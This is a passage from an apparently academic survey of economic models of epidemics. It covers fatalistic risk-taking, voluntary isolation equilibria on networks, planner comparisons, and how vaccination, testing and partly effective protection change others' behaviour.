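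O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Risky Behavior Among Youths*, worked out the general logic for a person who repeats a risky act, such as unprotected sex. If each act carries an independent risk p, the probability of harm after n acts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A higher p always raises this total, but it raises the risk added by one more act only if n is below −1/ln(1 − p). If n is above that value, a higher p lowers the added risk. At the turning point, where n equals that value, the total risk is 1 − 1/e, about 63%. Anna's example compares two widely separated levels of contact instead of one additional act. At its turning point, the two total risks are 52% and 78%, on either side of 63%.

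Someone who abstains completely never becomes a fatalist in this model. A higher p makes any amount of the activity worse overall, so a person who already preferred none still does. This matches the result for full isolation. Fatalism can arise only among people who will take part to some extent whatever the risk.

O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a similar reaction among people choosing between two activities, one riskier and more enjoyable than the other. If people learn that the safer activity is more dangerous than they thought, some will switch to the riskier one instead of giving up both. Someone who hears that condoms don't fully prevent pregnancy may stop using them. In the same way, if Anna learned that careful contact protects less well than she believed, she would have less reason to be careful, even though her estimate of her risk would rise.

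Their argument applies only when the total risk is substantial and the harm is all or nothing. HIV infection fits the second condition well. A respiratory infection may not, because people can catch many such infections again, and a larger dose of virus might cause worse illness. In either case, each additional contact would still add some expected harm, even for someone who was bound to be infected. Amini and Minca rule out reinfection and let severity depend only on the person's type and on x, so their model allows fatalism at full strength whenever κ is flat.

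Economists had studied the idea in models of the AIDS epidemic some years earlier. In *Choices, Beliefs, and Infectious Disease Dynamics* (Auld 1996, a working paper published in a journal in 2003), people respond to a growing epidemic by either adjusting their risky behaviour a little or stopping it. People who are pessimistic about the epidemic's future take more risks now. Those most inclined to high-risk activity tend to cut back less than others, and those at very high risk may even increase it. *Integrating Behavioral Choice into Epidemiological Models of AIDS* (Kremer 1996) reached a similar conclusion about people with many partners.

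Later models look more closely at what people believe about the risk of a single exposure. Sterck (2014), in *HIV/AIDS and Fatalism*, starts from the observation that most non-specialists overestimate how easily HIV spreads. Overestimating the risk gives them a reason to use condoms, but after one unprotected encounter it may also lead them to believe that "the die is cast" and stop using condoms for good.

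Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, separates exposures that a person can still avoid from those that have already happened or are bound to happen. With n exposures of the second kind, a person considering a little more risk becomes fatalistic once the believed risk per exposure exceeds 1 − e^(−1/n). The threshold is 63% for one such exposure, 22% for four and about 10% for ten. Past exposures count only while the person doesn't know whether they led to infection, so a negative test can remove that source of fatalism, but it doesn't remove future exposures, such as those Anna can't avoid at work. Kerwin's experiment in Malawi and an online experiment during the pandemic, reported in *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, both found signs of fatalistic reactions.

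Two other reasons for taking risks in a severe epidemic can be mistaken for fatalism. In *Infection arbitrage*, people may seek out infection early because it would do them more harm later, when hospitals are full. A fatalist gains nothing from infection but sees little point in trying to avoid it. The second reason is psychological. In *Prospect Theory Based Individual Irrationality Modelling and Behavior Inducement in Pandemic Control* (2023), people underestimate large probabilities and take more risks when the danger is high. Anna's fatalism does not depend on this mistake, so correcting people's estimates would not remove it.

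### Who is most exposed to fatalism

People with many contacts are the most likely to become fatalistic. If normal contact is twice as risky per edge as careful contact, as in Anna's example, and κ is constant, lower immunity never weakens the case for caution for someone with three contacts. With four contacts, it starts to weaken the case when x falls below 0.14. The threshold is 0.65 with ten contacts and 0.83 with twenty. At each of these thresholds, even a careful person would have slightly more than a 50% chance of catching the infection.

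The infectiousness of the disease has a similar effect. Suppose Anna again has ten contacts and careful contact still halves the risk per edge. If an infected neighbour would infect her with probability 0.1 under normal contact, she never becomes fatalistic. If that probability is 0.2, she becomes fatalistic when x is below 0.31, and if it is 0.8, when x is below 0.83. Unless people take more precautions, a more infectious disease also lowers x, making it more likely to fall below these thresholds.

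A health system that copes better with small epidemics than with large ones counteracts fatalism, but perhaps not enough for the best-connected people. With Amini and Minca's κ(x) and Anna's two levels of contact, A2 holds only for people with at most twelve contacts. For people with twenty contacts, normal contact causes 11 extra serious cases per 10,000 at x = 0 and 44 at x = 0.75. In a town with unequal numbers of contacts, a fall in immunity could therefore make most people more careful but make those with the most contacts, who contribute most to the spread, less careful.

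## From individual choices back to immunity: the equilibrium

In the ten-contact network, 57% of susceptible people would isolate if they expected a network immunity of 0.62. But immunity is 0.62 only when 50% of them isolate. If 57% do, immunity rises to 0.70, so the expectation turns out to be wrong, and some of those who stayed at home would have done better to go out.

In *Pandemic Risks and Equilibrium Social Distancing in Heterogeneous Networks* (2020), a companion paper that applies their game to COVID-19, Amini and Minca look for an equilibrium between expected and actual immunity. People choose their activity based on the level of immunity they expect, and the epidemic then produces an actual level. In equilibrium, the two levels are equal. Lelarge uses the same idea for computer security and calls it a fulfilled-expectations equilibrium.

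Anna needs to forecast only x, because x contains everything about other people's behaviour that affects her risk. This makes the model a mean-field game, in which each player responds to an aggregate too large for one person to influence. *Mean-field game approach to epidemic propagation on networks* (2025) computes an equilibrium of this kind for people's contact rates, first in networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours and then in a network based on real contact data.

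### Finding the equilibrium

People expect a level of immunity z, and their choices produce an actual level A(z). When the only choices are isolation and normal life, susceptible people isolate if their loss is above the threshold at z. This determines the share g of susceptible people who isolate, and the equation for network immunity then gives A(z) from g.

The equilibrium is the value at which A(z) = z. With the same numbers as before, including a payoff of 1 from normal life, the two steps give:

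| Expected immunity, z | Share who isolate | Actual immunity, A(z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 91% | 0.94 |
| 0.62 | 57% | 0.70 |
| 0.65 | 53% | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 35% | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 2% | 0.05 |

Both extreme expectations are badly wrong. If everyone expects the worst, nearly everyone stays at home and the epidemic hardly spreads. If everyone expects to be safe, hardly anyone isolates and almost every neighbour catches the infection.

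In equilibrium, about 53% of susceptible people isolate, immunity is 0.65, and an active person has a 71% risk of infection. The threshold loss is about 63, so Ben, whose loss would be 40, goes out, while Anna, whose loss would be 70, stays at home. About a third of initially susceptible people catch the infection, compared with 98% if nobody isolated.

People freely accept a 71% risk of infection because only about 2.2% of infections at this level of immunity are severe, so the chance of a severe infection is about 1.6%. For Ben, that chance multiplied by a loss of 40 is 0.63, less than the 1 he gains from normal life.

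### Why there is only one

Amini and Minca prove that the game has at most one equilibrium. Their proof also covers populations with different types of people, unequal numbers of contacts and several activity levels. It compares a lower expectation, z₁, with a higher one, z₂.

Under assumption A2, some people are more active when they expect z₂ than when they expect z₁, and nobody is less active.

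More activity makes each person more likely to catch the infection from an infected neighbour. So for any x below one, the right side of the network immunity equation is lower when people expect z₂ than when they expect z₁.

At x₁, the actual immunity that results from z₁, the old right side equals x₁, so the new right side is below x₁. At x = 0 the new right side is still above zero. It must therefore equal x somewhere between zero and x₁, and this is the new solution. So actual immunity is lower under the higher expectation (A(z₂) < A(z₁)).

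A(z) slopes downwards and the diagonal, where expected and actual immunity are equal, slopes upwards, so they cross at most once. A(z) is above the diagonal at z = 0 and below it at z = 1, so they do cross if a small change in expectations never causes a sudden jump in the number of people isolating.

The proof by Amini and Minca also uses assumption A1, about the order of the thresholds, but the uniqueness result needs only A2.

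Without A2, however, there can be several equilibria. One example is the town where people can only choose between careful and normal contact, severity is constant, and being infected lowers each person's payoff by 100 on average. Suppose that normal contact adds 13 to a person's payoff compared with careful contact, and that 5% of people are infected at the start. If everyone is careful, immunity is about 0.20. Switching to normal contact would then raise a person's risk of infection by 15 percentage points, which lowers their payoff by 15, more than the 13 they would gain, so everyone stays careful. If everyone has normal contact, immunity is only 0.01. Infection is then so likely that being careful would lower a person's risk by just 10 points, which adds 10 to their payoff, less than the 13 they would lose, so everyone keeps normal contact.

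Both outcomes are equilibria, and everyone is better off in the careful one. There are two equilibria because people who cannot isolate completely become fatalistic. Lelarge describes a similar difficulty in network security, where a coordination problem typically arises when each user's protection gives others more reason to protect themselves.

### Getting there

The proof shows that a town has only one equilibrium, but it doesn't show that the town will reach it. Suppose a new strain arrives every winter, earlier infections give no protection against it, and people expect each winter's immunity to equal the last one's. If they start by expecting 0.62, actual immunity over the next four winters is 0.70, 0.56, 0.78 and 0.35. Each error is larger than the one before. Too many people go out after a mild winter, and too many stay at home after a bad one.

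This happens because A(z) is steep near the equilibrium. When expected immunity rises by 0.01, actual immunity falls by about 0.018. If people moved their expectation only halfway towards the latest result, they would be within 0.01 of the equilibrium after two winters.

The equilibrium is therefore a reasonable prediction when people think ahead or learn slowly from experience, but a poor one when they all react strongly to the latest news. Amini and Minca avoid this problem by assuming that everyone chooses once, with a correct forecast.

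### Contacts as substitutes

The downward slope of A(z) also settles how other people's contacts affect Anna's, at least as far as infection risk is concerned. Anna's loss is 70, and normal life is worth 1 more to her than isolation. Her gain from going out depends on how many others isolate:

| | 50% of others isolate | 60% of others isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Network immunity | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Anna's chance of severe infection if active | 1.8% | 1.1% |
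| Anna's gain from going out | −0.23 | 0.21 |

The more other people go out, the less Anna gains from going out, and if enough of them do, she would rather stay at home. Her contacts and theirs are therefore strategic substitutes.

Yet protection and contacts are still complements. Anna goes out in the second column because immunity is higher, as A2 implies. The two results are consistent because contacts reduce immunity. If a is other people's activity and D(x) is Anna's gain from going out, then D rises with x and x falls as a rises, so D(x) falls as a rises.

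Anna's choice and other people's choices are still substitutes when we describe them in terms of distancing instead of contacts. Other people's distancing raises immunity, which lowers Anna's gain from distancing.

Lelarge says a protective measure has a "total effect" if one person's use of it benefits others, and a "marginal effect" if that use gives others more reason to adopt it themselves. Isolation in this game has the total effect without the marginal one. Each person who isolates makes Anna safer, which weakens her reason to isolate.

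### What the word "complementarity" can hide

Other people's protection encourages Anna to keep her contacts, an effect correctly called strategic complementarity. In the full cycle, people's contacts also change the level of protection, and through infection risk, one person's contacts discourage another's. Calling the whole process a game of strategic complementarity would therefore wrongly suggest that these contact choices reinforce one another.

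The mistake would lead to wrong predictions. In a game where contacts were complements, a town could have a busy equilibrium and a quiet one, and a small push might move it from one to the other. Under A2 there is only one equilibrium. (Social benefits, the gains from being active when others are too, can change this, but they work through the payoff from activity and not through immunity.)

Because contacts are substitutes here, people's reactions also dampen a disturbance. Suppose that one in ten susceptible people, chosen at random, has a job that makes isolation impossible. If nobody else reacted, the share isolating would fall from 53% to 47%, and immunity would fall from 0.65 to 0.58. But the lower immunity leads some of the others to stay at home. In the new equilibrium 51% isolate and immunity is 0.62, so the reaction makes up for about 60% of the initial drop in isolation. If contacts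 were complements, the people forced to go out would have led others to go out too, amplifying the initial drop.

The same dampening limits what voluntary isolation can achieve. Suppose an outbreak begins with a few cases in a town where everyone is susceptible. If enough people isolated to push the reproduction number below one, no large outbreak could occur, and each person's risk would be close to zero. Almost nobody would then have a reason to isolate, and the reproduction number would rise above one again. In equilibrium, therefore, purely self-interested people cannot prevent the epidemic by isolating unless they place almost no value on normal life.

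### When people misjudge immunity

Amini and Minca also consider people who overestimate network immunity by 1% when deciding whether to isolate. They vary the payoff from normal life and compare the results with those for people who judge immunity correctly. With the overestimate, fewer people isolate and more become infected. Amini and Minca conclude that such an error "can lead to a large scale epidemics" even when the payoff from contacts is low.

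The effect is in the right direction but small when one solves their equations with the parameters given for the experiment. At a payoff of 1, the share of people isolating falls from 52.7% to 52.3%, and the share of susceptible people who catch the infection rises from 33.5% to 34.0%. At a payoff of 0.1, where far more people isolate, the share infected rises from 5.4% to 5.9%.

This is partly because the error is a percentage of actual immunity. When people go out because they feel too safe, they reduce immunity, and the level they perceive falls too. Even a 20% overestimate therefore has a limited effect. In that case, 47% of susceptible people isolate, and 42% catch the infection.

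A fixed mistaken forecast is more dangerous because nothing corrects it. If a public authority convinced everyone before the epidemic that immunity would be 0.78, 20% above the correct equilibrium, only 29% would isolate. Actual immunity would be about 0.35, and 65% of susceptible people would catch the infection. The damage depends on the size of the original error and on whether people can revise their judgement as others respond to it.

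### Why a planner would want more isolation

Anna's isolation also protects people she might otherwise have infected, but her payoff doesn't include this benefit. Because of this externality, one would expect people to isolate too little.

Amini and Minca state this as a theorem for regular networks, in which everyone has the same number of contacts, and for a choice between full isolation and normal life. They compare the equilibrium with the choice of a social planner, an imaginary authority that decides who isolates so as to make the average payoff as high as possible. For any given share g, the planner isolates the people with the largest losses. With isolation worth zero and normal life worth π, the average payoff is:

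W(g) = π(1 − g) − κ(x) × (1 − q^d) × M(g)

The first term is the value of normal life to those who have it. M(g) is the sum of the losses that active people would suffer if severely ill, divided by the number of susceptible people. Multiplying M(g) by the infection risk and the severity gives the expected harm.

The theorem holds, but the paper's proof needs repair. It leaves the infection probability, 1 − q^d, out of the planner's objective, as if every active person were certain to catch the infection. It also tests only whether slightly more isolation than the equilibrium share would raise the average payoff, which does not rule out a best choice far below the equilibrium.

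A corrected argument starts with nobody isolating and adds people one at a time, in order from largest loss to smallest. Until the share of people isolating reaches its equilibrium level, the next person to isolate has at least as large a loss as the person who is indifferent in equilibrium. Immunity is also no higher than in equilibrium, so the chance of a severe infection is at least as great. The indifferent person breaks even by isolating in equilibrium, so the next person to isolate gains or breaks even.

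When another person isolates, immunity rises, so everyone who remains active gains too. The average payoff therefore rises up to the equilibrium share, and the planner never wants less isolation than people choose for themselves. At the equilibrium share, the next person is indifferent between isolating and staying active, but the active people would still gain if that person isolated, so the planner chooses more isolation.

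The exception is a town where nobody isolates in equilibrium because normal life is worth so much that even the person with the largest loss strictly prefers it. The planner may then also leave everyone active. The argument also holds when severity is constant rather than rising as hospitals get crowded, since extra isolation still lowers the infection risk.

For the ten-contact network, the formula gives:

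| | Nobody isolates | Equilibrium | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share isolating | 0% | 53% | 62% |
| Network immunity | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Infection risk of an active person | 98% | 71% | 56% |
| Reproduction number | 2.82 | 1.33 | 1.08 |
| Susceptible people who catch the infection | 98% | 34% | 21% |
| Average payoff | −6.2 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Voluntary isolation achieves most of the possible improvement over doing nothing, but it still leaves a large externality. At the equilibrium, one more person who isolates is no worse off on balance, while everyone else gains a total of about 0.97, almost as much as normal life is worth to one person. Slightly more than half of this gain comes from lower severity and the rest from fewer infections.

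The balance between these two benefits also matters in the COVID-19 application. Amini and Minca divide adults into seven age groups with different death rates, numbers of contacts and values placed on life. They assume that 10% of people are infected at the start and that half the value of a year of life depends on social contact. When death rates don't depend on the size of the epidemic, the share who isolate in equilibrium ranges from 25% of people in their twenties to 73% of those over 80, which is close to the planner's choice. When death rates rise as immunity falls, the gains from following the planner are about ten times larger. The death rates date from early 2020 and reach 13.4% for the oldest group, so the exact shares deserve less weight than this contrast.

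*Internal and External Effects of Social Distancing in a Pandemic* (Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer, 2020) uses a different model of the same pandemic and estimates the expected cost of COVID-19 in the United States at $12,700 per person if people chose their own distancing and $8,100 under the best policy. Most of the improvement comes from accepting more long-lasting distancing in exchange for fewer deaths. Neither outcome involves extreme restrictions, and the effective reproduction number never falls far below one.

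These results concern how much people isolate in total. In a town where some people have more contacts than others, a planner would also care about who isolates. If the best-connected people isolated, the planner might want some people with few contacts to go out more than they do in equilibrium. The theorem for regular networks does not cover this case.

Even in a regular network, the planner's choice would not last if people could choose for themselves. The planner also isolates people whose losses are between about 50 and 63, who would go out in equilibrium. They would prefer a normal life, and their isolation mainly benefits others. Once immunity has reached 0.76, going out is so much safer that only a third of susceptible people would still want to isolate. To keep 62% at home, the planner would need rules, payments or people's concern for one another.

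## When one group is protected: how the others respond

Suppose that a campaign vaccinates 30% of the population of the ten-contact network just before the outbreak. The vaccine works perfectly and goes to people chosen at random among those who are not yet infected. As before, 5% of the population starts out infected, so the susceptible share falls from 95% to 65%. If a share g of the remaining susceptible people isolate, network immunity solves:

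x = 0.30 + 0.65 × [g + (1 − g)(0.67 + 0.33x)⁹]

In Amini and Minca's model, a vaccinated neighbour counts as healthy however often they go out. Only changes in behaviour among unvaccinated people can therefore affect the epidemic.

| | Unvaccinated people isolating | Network immunity | Infection risk of an active person | New infections, share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vaccine | 53% | 0.65 | 71% | 32% |
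| 30% vaccinated, nobody else reacts | 53% | 0.82 | 46% | 14% |
| 30% vaccinated, others react | 40% | 0.73 | 61% | 24% |

("Unvaccinated people" here leaves out those infected at the start.)

The situation in the second row cannot last if people choose for themselves. At an immunity of 0.82, only about 19% of unvaccinated people would still want to isolate. As the others go out, immunity falls and settles at 0.73. This reaction cancels a little over half of the gain in immunity and about three-fifths of the fall in an active person's risk.

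Ben, whose loss would be 40, was already going out. His expected harm falls from 0.63 to 0.47, so he is better off. Anna, whose loss would be 70, used to isolate. Her expected harm from going out is now 0.83, less than the benefit of 1 she gets from normal life, so she goes out and accepts a 61% risk of infection.

Because of people like Anna, the average unvaccinated person's chance of infection rises from 34% to 37%. But nobody is worse off, because Anna could still isolate and chooses not to. A rise in infections among the unprotected is therefore poor evidence that a vaccination campaign has harmed them.

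### Why the reaction cancels only part of the gain

The reaction is partial because people have different losses. Those who were only just isolating, with losses of about 64, come out first after the campaign. People with losses of 70 or 80 follow, and the higher a person's loss, the lower the risk must be. The process stops at people with a loss of about 84, who are indifferent between isolating and coming out when the chance of a severe infection is 1.2%. When there was no vaccine, the indifferent person accepted a chance of 1.6%.

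If everyone had the same loss of about 63, the reaction would cancel the whole gain. Everyone would be indifferent between isolating and going out at a 1.6% chance of severe infection, which occurs only when immunity is 0.65. After the campaign, unvaccinated people would stop isolating until immunity returned to that level. The share isolating would drop from 53% to 31%, and the outbreak would infect 32% of the population, exactly as many as without the vaccine. The campaign would not make unvaccinated people safer, but it would still be worthwhile because vaccinated people could live normally without risk.

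In this model, unvaccinated people's reaction can't more than cancel the gain in immunity. If immunity fell below its old level, they would isolate at least as much as before. With 30% of the town also immune, immunity would then be higher than before, which is a contradiction.

The size of the reaction also depends on who gets the doses. If they go to the 30% of the population with the largest losses, immunity stays at 0.65 and nobody else changes their behaviour, because these people were all isolating and so their edges were already healthy. If the doses go to the people with the smallest losses, who would all have gone out, immunity rises to 0.77 and an active person's risk falls to 55%. But these people were already living normally with little expected loss, so they gain much less from the vaccine themselves than the high-loss group does.

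### What immune people's contacts do to everyone else

Vaccinated people usually start going out more. Whether this affects Anna depends on how people meet, and epidemic models use two main rules.

Under proportionate mixing, Anna decides how many contacts to have, and her partners are drawn from everyone in proportion to how active they are. Suppose 10% of people in a town are infectious, 50% are susceptible and 40% are immune, and everyone is equally active. If Anna has ten contacts a week, one of them is infectious on average. If the immune people then double their activity, they make up a larger share of the people she might meet, and the average number of infectious contacts among her ten falls to about 0.7. Each contact is now safer, so she has more reason to go out.

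Under quadratic matching, the rate at which two people meet is proportional to the product of their activity levels. If immune people double their activity, Anna meets fourteen people a week instead of ten. The extra four are all immune and she still meets one infectious person, so her risk is unchanged. Dasaratha uses this rule in *Virus Dynamics with Behavioral Responses* (2022) and notes that the behaviour of recovered people then affects neither the choices of susceptible people nor the infection rate.

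Which rule is more realistic depends on the activity. Anna's dinners are closer to proportionate mixing, because she fills a fixed number of evenings and an evening with an immune friend replaces one with somebody else. A train or a supermarket is closer to quadratic matching, because extra immune passengers don't remove the infectious one from the carriage. In the network of Amini and Minca, the result here is the same as under quadratic matching, because Anna's ten edges are fixed and, once Ben is immune, how often he goes out doesn't affect her.

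Dilution can also come from people who are merely uninfected. Toxvaerd (2010), in *Recurrent Infection and Externalities in Prevention*, notes this in the AIDS models of Kremer and Auld, in which people decide whether to enter a pool of sexual partners. A susceptible person who enters makes the pool safer for other susceptible people, which encourages them to enter too. Contacts are then strategic complements, even though nobody enjoys a busier pool more, and the epidemic may have several possible long-run levels. Contacts are substitutes in the isolation game of Amini and Minca, which has no dilution of this kind.

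### A model of activity from day to day

Players in Amini and Minca's model choose once for the whole epidemic, while people in Dasaratha's model adjust their activity continuously as the number of infectious people changes. Activity at level y has the payoff y − ay², where a is a positive number, so each additional unit of activity is worth less than the one before. If there were no disease, everyone would choose the normal level, 1/(2a).

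Infected people have no symptoms yet in the baseline model. They don't know that they are infected, so they behave like susceptible people. Somebody who has not recovered from the disease is susceptible with probability S/(S + I), where S and I are again the susceptible and infectious shares of the population. Catching the infection costs C, and β is now the probability that a meeting between an infectious and a susceptible person transmits it. If the others choose activity y and Anna chooses y_A, her payoff at that moment is:

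y_A − a(y_A)² − Cβ × y_A × y × IS/(S + I)

She raises her activity until a little more of it adds as much expected harm as benefit, which gives 1 − 2a(y_A) − Cβy × IS/(S + I) = 0. Since everyone in the baseline model is alike, y_A equals y in equilibrium, and solving for y gives the activity formula:

y = 1 / (2a + Cβ × IS/(S + I))

The second term in the denominator, D, represents the danger. It grows with the cost of infection, the transmission probability and the number of infectious people. Activity falls as D rises.

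New infections occur at the rate βSI × y². Activity, y, is squared because the susceptible and the infectious person have both cut back, so halving everyone's activity removes three-quarters of the meetings between them. The behavioural response can therefore outweigh the direct effect of a protective measure.

### When safer meetings mean more infections

Dasaratha shows that this happens exactly when

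Cβ × IS/(S + I) > 2a

which he calls the "high infection risk" condition. By the activity formula, it is the same as saying that people have cut their activity to less than half its normal level.

An example shows why half is the dividing line. In units where 2a is 1, normal activity is also 1. If the danger is 3, activity falls to a quarter. A mask rule that makes each meeting a third less likely to transmit the infection lowers the danger to 2, and activity rises to a third. Infections are proportional to the transmission probability times the square of activity, so they change by a factor of (2/3) × (1/3)²/(1/4)², or about 1.19, which is a 19% increase. If the danger starts at 0.5 instead, activity rises only from 67% to 75% of normal, and the same masks reduce infections by 16%.

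Two other reversals occur under the same condition. A treatment that makes infection less harmful raises the total harm from new infections, because there are so many more of them. And an increase in the number of infectious people, with the number of recovered people unchanged, lowers the rate of new infections. (This last result also requires that there be fewer infectious than susceptible people.)

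When danger falls, people become more active, and their immediate payoff still rises. In equilibrium, the payoff of someone who has not recovered is ay², including the expected cost of infection. The people in Dasaratha's model are myopic, however, so this formula leaves out how today's additional infections affect the rest of the epidemic. He also considers people who look ahead and finds the same condition for a brief change in risk, with C adjusted because someone infected now can't be infected later. The reaction is stronger if people also enjoy activity more when others are active.

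Dasaratha runs the model with rough values for COVID-19 to judge when the condition might hold in practice. In these runs, an infection lasts 14 days and is as bad as losing six months of normal activity. The condition never holds with a basic reproduction number of 2.5, an estimate for the original strain. With 7, an estimate for the delta variant, it holds near the peak and for some time afterwards. The conclusion is the same for any loss between three and twelve months.

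The cost of infection matters so little because a higher cost makes people more careful but also keeps prevalence lower. At the peak, each infectious person infects one other on average, so R₀ × S × (activity as a share of normal)² equals one. If activity is below half its normal level then, R₀ × S must be above four. In an outbreak that starts from a few cases, danger can rise only while infections are rising, so the condition can never be met if R₀ is four or less.

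Making part of the population fully immune has a different effect from making every meeting slightly safer. In the baseline model, moving some people from the susceptible to the immune group always lowers the current infection rate if fewer people are infectious than susceptible. The others have little reason to react at first, because the number of infectious people they might meet has not yet changed. They react later, when prevalence falls.

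### High-risk people who stay at home because others go out

Dasaratha also considers a population of two groups, which he calls young and old. Both enjoy activity equally, but infection harms the old more. If everyone were alike, activity would never fall to zero, because going out is safe when everyone else stays home. With two groups, the young may remain active enough that an old person's best choice is to see nobody.

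An old person's first small amount of activity has a benefit of 1 per unit. If the other old people are at home, its expected cost is the cost of an infection to the old, times β, times the activity of the infectious young, times the probability that the old person is still susceptible. When this product is above 1, the old withdraw completely. (The inequality printed in Dasaratha's proposition points the other way, but the payoffs require this direction.)

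In one of his simulations, the groups are equally large, and an infection counts as a loss of three months of normal activity for the young and a year for the old. The old stop going out as the epidemic grows and come back quickly when it has eased. According to the formula, with an R₀ of 7, they stop when about 3% of the young are infectious.

Old people go out again only when prevalence among the young is lower than it was when they began staying home, because after weeks at home they are almost certainly still susceptible. An old person who is still going out may already have caught the infection without knowing it, and so has a little less to fear from another meeting.

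The two-group model shows how protecting one group can harm another. Suppose that 2.5% of the young are infectious. The young reduce their activity to about 78% of normal, and the expected cost of an old person's first unit of activity is 0.89, so the old still go out a little. If a treatment then makes the infection harmless to the young but no less contagious, the young return to normal activity and the cost to the old rises to 1.14. The old now stay at home, which leaves them worse off even if none of them falls ill. They are harmed because the protected people become more active while still able to infect others. In the vaccination example at the start of the section, the protected people couldn't pass on the infection, so their going out harmed nobody.

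### Testing that leaves some groups no safer

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2020), in *Testing, Voluntary Social Distancing and the Spread of an Infection*, find a similar problem with testing. In their model, each person chooses an activity level between zero and one, and two people come into contact with a probability proportional to the product of their levels. The infection starts with one random person and spreads along the contacts. Testing identifies some infected people, who isolate but may infect a few others first. Each person's payoff is the value of their activity minus their probability of infection. Being tested also lowers the payoff slightly. High-value people gain more from activity than low-value people do.

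Acemoglu and colleagues first hold activity fixed and prove that more testing then always reduces infections. They then let people choose how active to be. A person's infection probability rises more and more slowly with their own activity, because an additional contact infects them only if the earlier contacts did not. Each person therefore prefers full activity or none to anything in between. When a group's overall activity is between these extremes, some members are fully active, the rest stay at home, and all are indifferent between the two.

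Suppose low-value people are in this position, and they gain 0.3 from being active and lose 1 if infected. They are indifferent between being active and staying home only if an active person's risk of infection is 30%. If half of them are active, about 15% of the group catches the infection. More testing would lower an active person's risk below 30%, so more of the group would go out until the risk returned to 30%. If 70% were then active, 21% of the group would catch the infection.

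This is the same complete reaction as in the vaccination example with identical losses. Total infections stayed constant there because the vaccinated had left the susceptible group, but they rise here because a test gives nobody immunity.

As testing expands from a low level, infections among high-value people first rise while some of them are still at home. Once they are all fully active, more testing makes them safer. Low-value people then begin to leave home, and infections in that group rise. Once everyone is fully active, additional testing reduces infections for all because nobody can respond by going out more.

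Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a planner who decides only whom to test may leave tests unused. With plenty of tests, the planner uses all of them and everyone lives normally. With somewhat fewer, the planner tests only high-value people and leaves the remaining tests unused, because using them would lead low-value people to go out. With still fewer, the planner uses all the tests on high-value people, and with very few, the planner tests nobody.

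In the 2020 version, the only reason to leave tests unused is the small cost of testing. In a large population, the people who go out because of the extra tests are indifferent between going out and staying at home, and high-value people's risk doesn't change, so the extra tests benefit nobody. If tests were free, the planner would be indifferent about using them. A planner who also cared about hospital crowding, which isn't in the model, would have a stronger reason to leave them unused.

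In an extension of the model, people decide separately how much to see each group. When tests are scarce and most people are high-value, the planner may test only low-value people. High-value people are the most likely to spread the virus, and leaving them untested discourages low-value people from meeting them.

The 2020 paper describes activity levels as "both strategic substitutes and complements". The journal version, *Testing, Voluntary Social Distancing, and the Spread of an Infection* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023), calls them "neither strategic substitutes nor complements". Both phrases mean that people may respond to others' activity by becoming either less or more active. Others' activity makes each contact more dangerous, which is a reason to cut back, but it can also make people fatalistic.

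People in the model choose either full activity or none. Fatalism doesn't affect that choice, so activity is a substitute, as in the isolation game. The ambiguity concerns intermediate levels of activity, which nobody chooses.

### Protection that works only partly

People who get a partly effective vaccine can still catch and pass on the infection. If the vaccine halves the risk of each contact, someone who more than doubles their contacts ends up with a higher risk than before. Economists and epidemiologists call this behaviour risk compensation.

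Modellers have estimated how much this response could reduce the benefits of an HIV vaccine. *The Potential Impact of Preventive HIV Vaccines in China* (2015) projects that a moderately good vaccine would prevent 23% of new infections in Sichuan between 2020 and 2030. If vaccinated people gave up all the safer behaviour that prevention programmes had encouraged, the figure would fall to 18%. In *Risk compensation after HIV-1 vaccination may accelerate viral adaptation and reduce cost-effectiveness* (2021), a vaccine that is 50% effective and reaches 70% of people costs $157 per infection prevented, and risk compensation roughly triples that cost. The vaccine remains useful in both models, but both assume a change in behaviour instead of deriving it from people's choices, so neither can predict how large the change would be.

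In *Interaction, Protection and Epidemics* (Goyal and Vigier, 2015), people choose their protection and their contacts together. Those who protect themselves interact more than those who don't, because protection makes each contact less risky and having more contacts makes protection more useful.

If people understand their risks, changing their own behavior after vaccination can't make them worse off as long as everyone else behaves as before. They could have kept their old habits and enjoyed the lower risk, so if they take more risks, they must prefer the result. A free and safe vaccine can therefore harm the people who take it only through changes in how others behave.

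Toxvaerd shows how this can happen with an infection that people can catch repeatedly. In the long run, some people take precautions and others don't, and they are indifferent between the two. For this to hold, the transmission rate times prevalence times the harm of an infection must equal the benefit of going without precautions. If a drug halves the transmission rate and some people still take precautions, long-run prevalence has to double, for example from 10% to 20%, to make people indifferent again. The drug therefore leaves more people ill without changing the long-run risk of an exposure.

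People do gain during the transition, when exposure is safer and prevalence has not yet adjusted. Their total welfare may therefore rise or fall. Toxvaerd's *Rational Disinhibition and Externalities in Prevention* (2019) applies the model to pre-exposure prophylaxis, the drugs that protect HIV-negative people against infection. He calls the additional exposure "disinhibition" and describes it as rational because it is each person's best response to a lower risk.

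Talamàs and Vohra (2020) reach the stronger conclusion in their title, *Free and perfectly safe but only partially effective vaccines can harm everyone*. Unlike the standard models, theirs lets people choose their partners, which makes risky contacts strategic complements. If Ben's only partner is Anna, he poses little risk to her, and a second partner would add a good deal to her risk. If Ben has several partners, Anna is already exposed to all of them through him, so a second partner of her own adds less. A vaccine can therefore lead people to form a much denser network.

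A small example with invented numbers shows how everyone can end up worse off. Each person has an 8% chance of catching an infection from outside the town, and an infected person passes it to every partner who isn't immune. An infection lowers a person's payoff by 100. A first partner raises it by 50, a second and third raise it by 11.5 each, and nobody has time for more than three.

Without a vaccine, everyone has one partner. A second would raise a person's risk of infection from 15% to 28%. That is an increase of 13 percentage points, and people accept at most 11.5 for another partner. Then everyone takes a vaccine that makes a random 30% of them immune, and nobody knows who is immune. If people still had one partner each, the risk would drop to 9%. But a second partner would now add only 6 percentage points, so people look for one, and then for a third.

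| | Partners per person | Infection risk | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vaccine | 1 | 15% | 35 |
| Vaccine that makes 30% immune | 3 | 66% | 7 |
| Vaccine that makes 80% immune | 3 | 3% | 70 |

Once everyone has three partners, nobody wants to be the only one to cut back. Giving up one partner would reduce a person's risk by only 6 points, because they would probably still catch the infection from one of the other two. Everyone would prefer the town as it was before the vaccine, but no one can restore that situation alone.

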